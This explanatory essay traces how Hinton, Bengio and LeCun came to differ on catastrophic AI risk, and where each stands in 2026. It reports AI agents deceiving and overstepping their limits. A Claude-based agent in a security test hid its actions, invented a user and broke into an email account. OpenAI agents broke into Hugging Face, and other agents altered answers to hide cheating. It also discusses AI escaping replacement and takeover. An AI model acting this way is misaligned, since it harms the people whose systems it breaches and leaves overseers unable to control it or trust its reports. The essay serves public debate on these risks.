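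David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories included Russell, Rees, Tegmark, Gates, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Horvitz and Selman's 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public, and Horvitz had said in 2015 that he did not believe AI presented any great risks. The 2015 open letter had avoided the word "extinction".

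"Alongside" is a much weaker comparison than Musk's "more dangerous than nukes". Signatories agreed that AI belonged on a short list of dangers that governments should prioritize. They did not have to agree on how likely extinction was or whether AI was more dangerous than nuclear war, so someone who shared Ord's estimates and someone who thought nuclear war was more likely to cause extinction could both sign. *The Washington Post* nevertheless reported that technology leaders considered the risk "on par with nukes".

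Bengio was more specific in his essay that August, where he compared the severity of the risks. He described catastrophic misuse of AI as being on a par with nuclear war and pandemics, then added "or even existential risk", which places the worst outcomes from AI above nuclear war in severity.

Critics suspected the company heads of seeking publicity or hoping to shape regulation in their own favour. The suspicion is reasonable for people who were selling AI, since claiming that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. But it explains little about professors who were not selling AI, such as Bengio, who had just decided that his life's work might be harmful.

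### Where the three stand in 2026

Hinton spoke in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an annual event in Toronto that he co-founded. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he admitted that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. The admission does not fit very well with his remark to Bostrom in 2015 that he was hopeless about AI. That remark is probably the better guide to what he thought then, since Khatchadourian heard it at the time.

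His view on controlling more intelligent systems has hardly changed. In Toronto he said, almost as he had eleven years earlier, that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things", which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in plain words.

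Hinton shared the stage with Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The case is some evidence for Hinton's point that a system can learn to produce answers people like without acquiring the goals they intended, but it is weaker evidence that a takeover could come within three years.

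Bengio now campaigns for governments to regulate AI. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Stanciuc reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) that Bengio wanted governments to license the most advanced AI as they license nuclear power. A week before the speech, he had called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons" in an interview with the news agency AFP, which RTL Today published as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In the interview he mentioned the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" and said that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

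In October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers. He recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed because neither side would leave the race first. That precedent is discouraging for a treaty, and he does not expect enough regulation in time. He has more hope for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, though as LawZero's founder he has an interest in believing this.

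LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He left Meta (formerly Facebook) and founded AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He argued that progress will be gradual and spread over many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and rule humanity. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes his opinion that today's AI merely repeats what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development.

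That is a large exception, because AI researchers mostly use mathematics and software to build better AI. Gradual progress also does not rule out a surprise. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimp, then a "village idiot", without raising any alarm. He said the next step might be very short, because the idiot's brain is almost identical to a genius's.

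### Two readings of the same break-in

LeCun and Bengio disagree most clearly about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the supposedly sealed test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote that the agents in recent incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

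LeCun is right that better containment would have stopped this attack. But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. If they were doing what they were asked only in the sense that the break-in helped with their assigned task, then LeCun has described the danger that Wiener and Russell warned about. Like the coffee robot, the agents didn't need a drive for power to act this way.

In 2019 LeCun argued that no existing AI system was autonomous, and that people were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they did not have even the beginning of a design for one. That argument no longer holds. His other argument, that competent engineers will build in safeguards, is harder to refute, although the safeguards at OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, failed.

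Bengio's account of self-preservation has a weakness too. He told the World Economic Forum that "almost every entity wants to preserve itself", so an AI that understood its makers' plan to replace it might try to escape. But living things want to preserve themselves because they evolved, which is LeCun's point. Russell's example of a robot that protects itself only to finish its task supports Bengio's conclusion better.

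### Arguments or new systems?

The early arguments did not persuade Bengio at first. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, and he had read Russell's book before it came out, but he kept working as before. In 2026 he said he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue with work he loved. He may have judged his earlier self too harshly, as people who change their minds often do, since his comments to LeCun in 2019 were more open than this account suggests. Still, he did not change course until he had used ChatGPT.

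ChatGPT changed Bengio's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. His reasons for fearing its arrival came from the literature he then went back to. ChatGPT alone could not have taught him that advanced AI might escape control, because it answered questions and did not try to escape. Hinton similarly revised his estimate, but his view of the risk did not have to change because he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine.

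LeCun had seen the same systems and knew the same arguments. He does not think language models understand the physical world well enough to become dangerous, and he has never accepted that a well-designed machine would resist its makers. So even if a new system shortened his forecast, he would not be alarmed unless he also lost confidence in the engineers.
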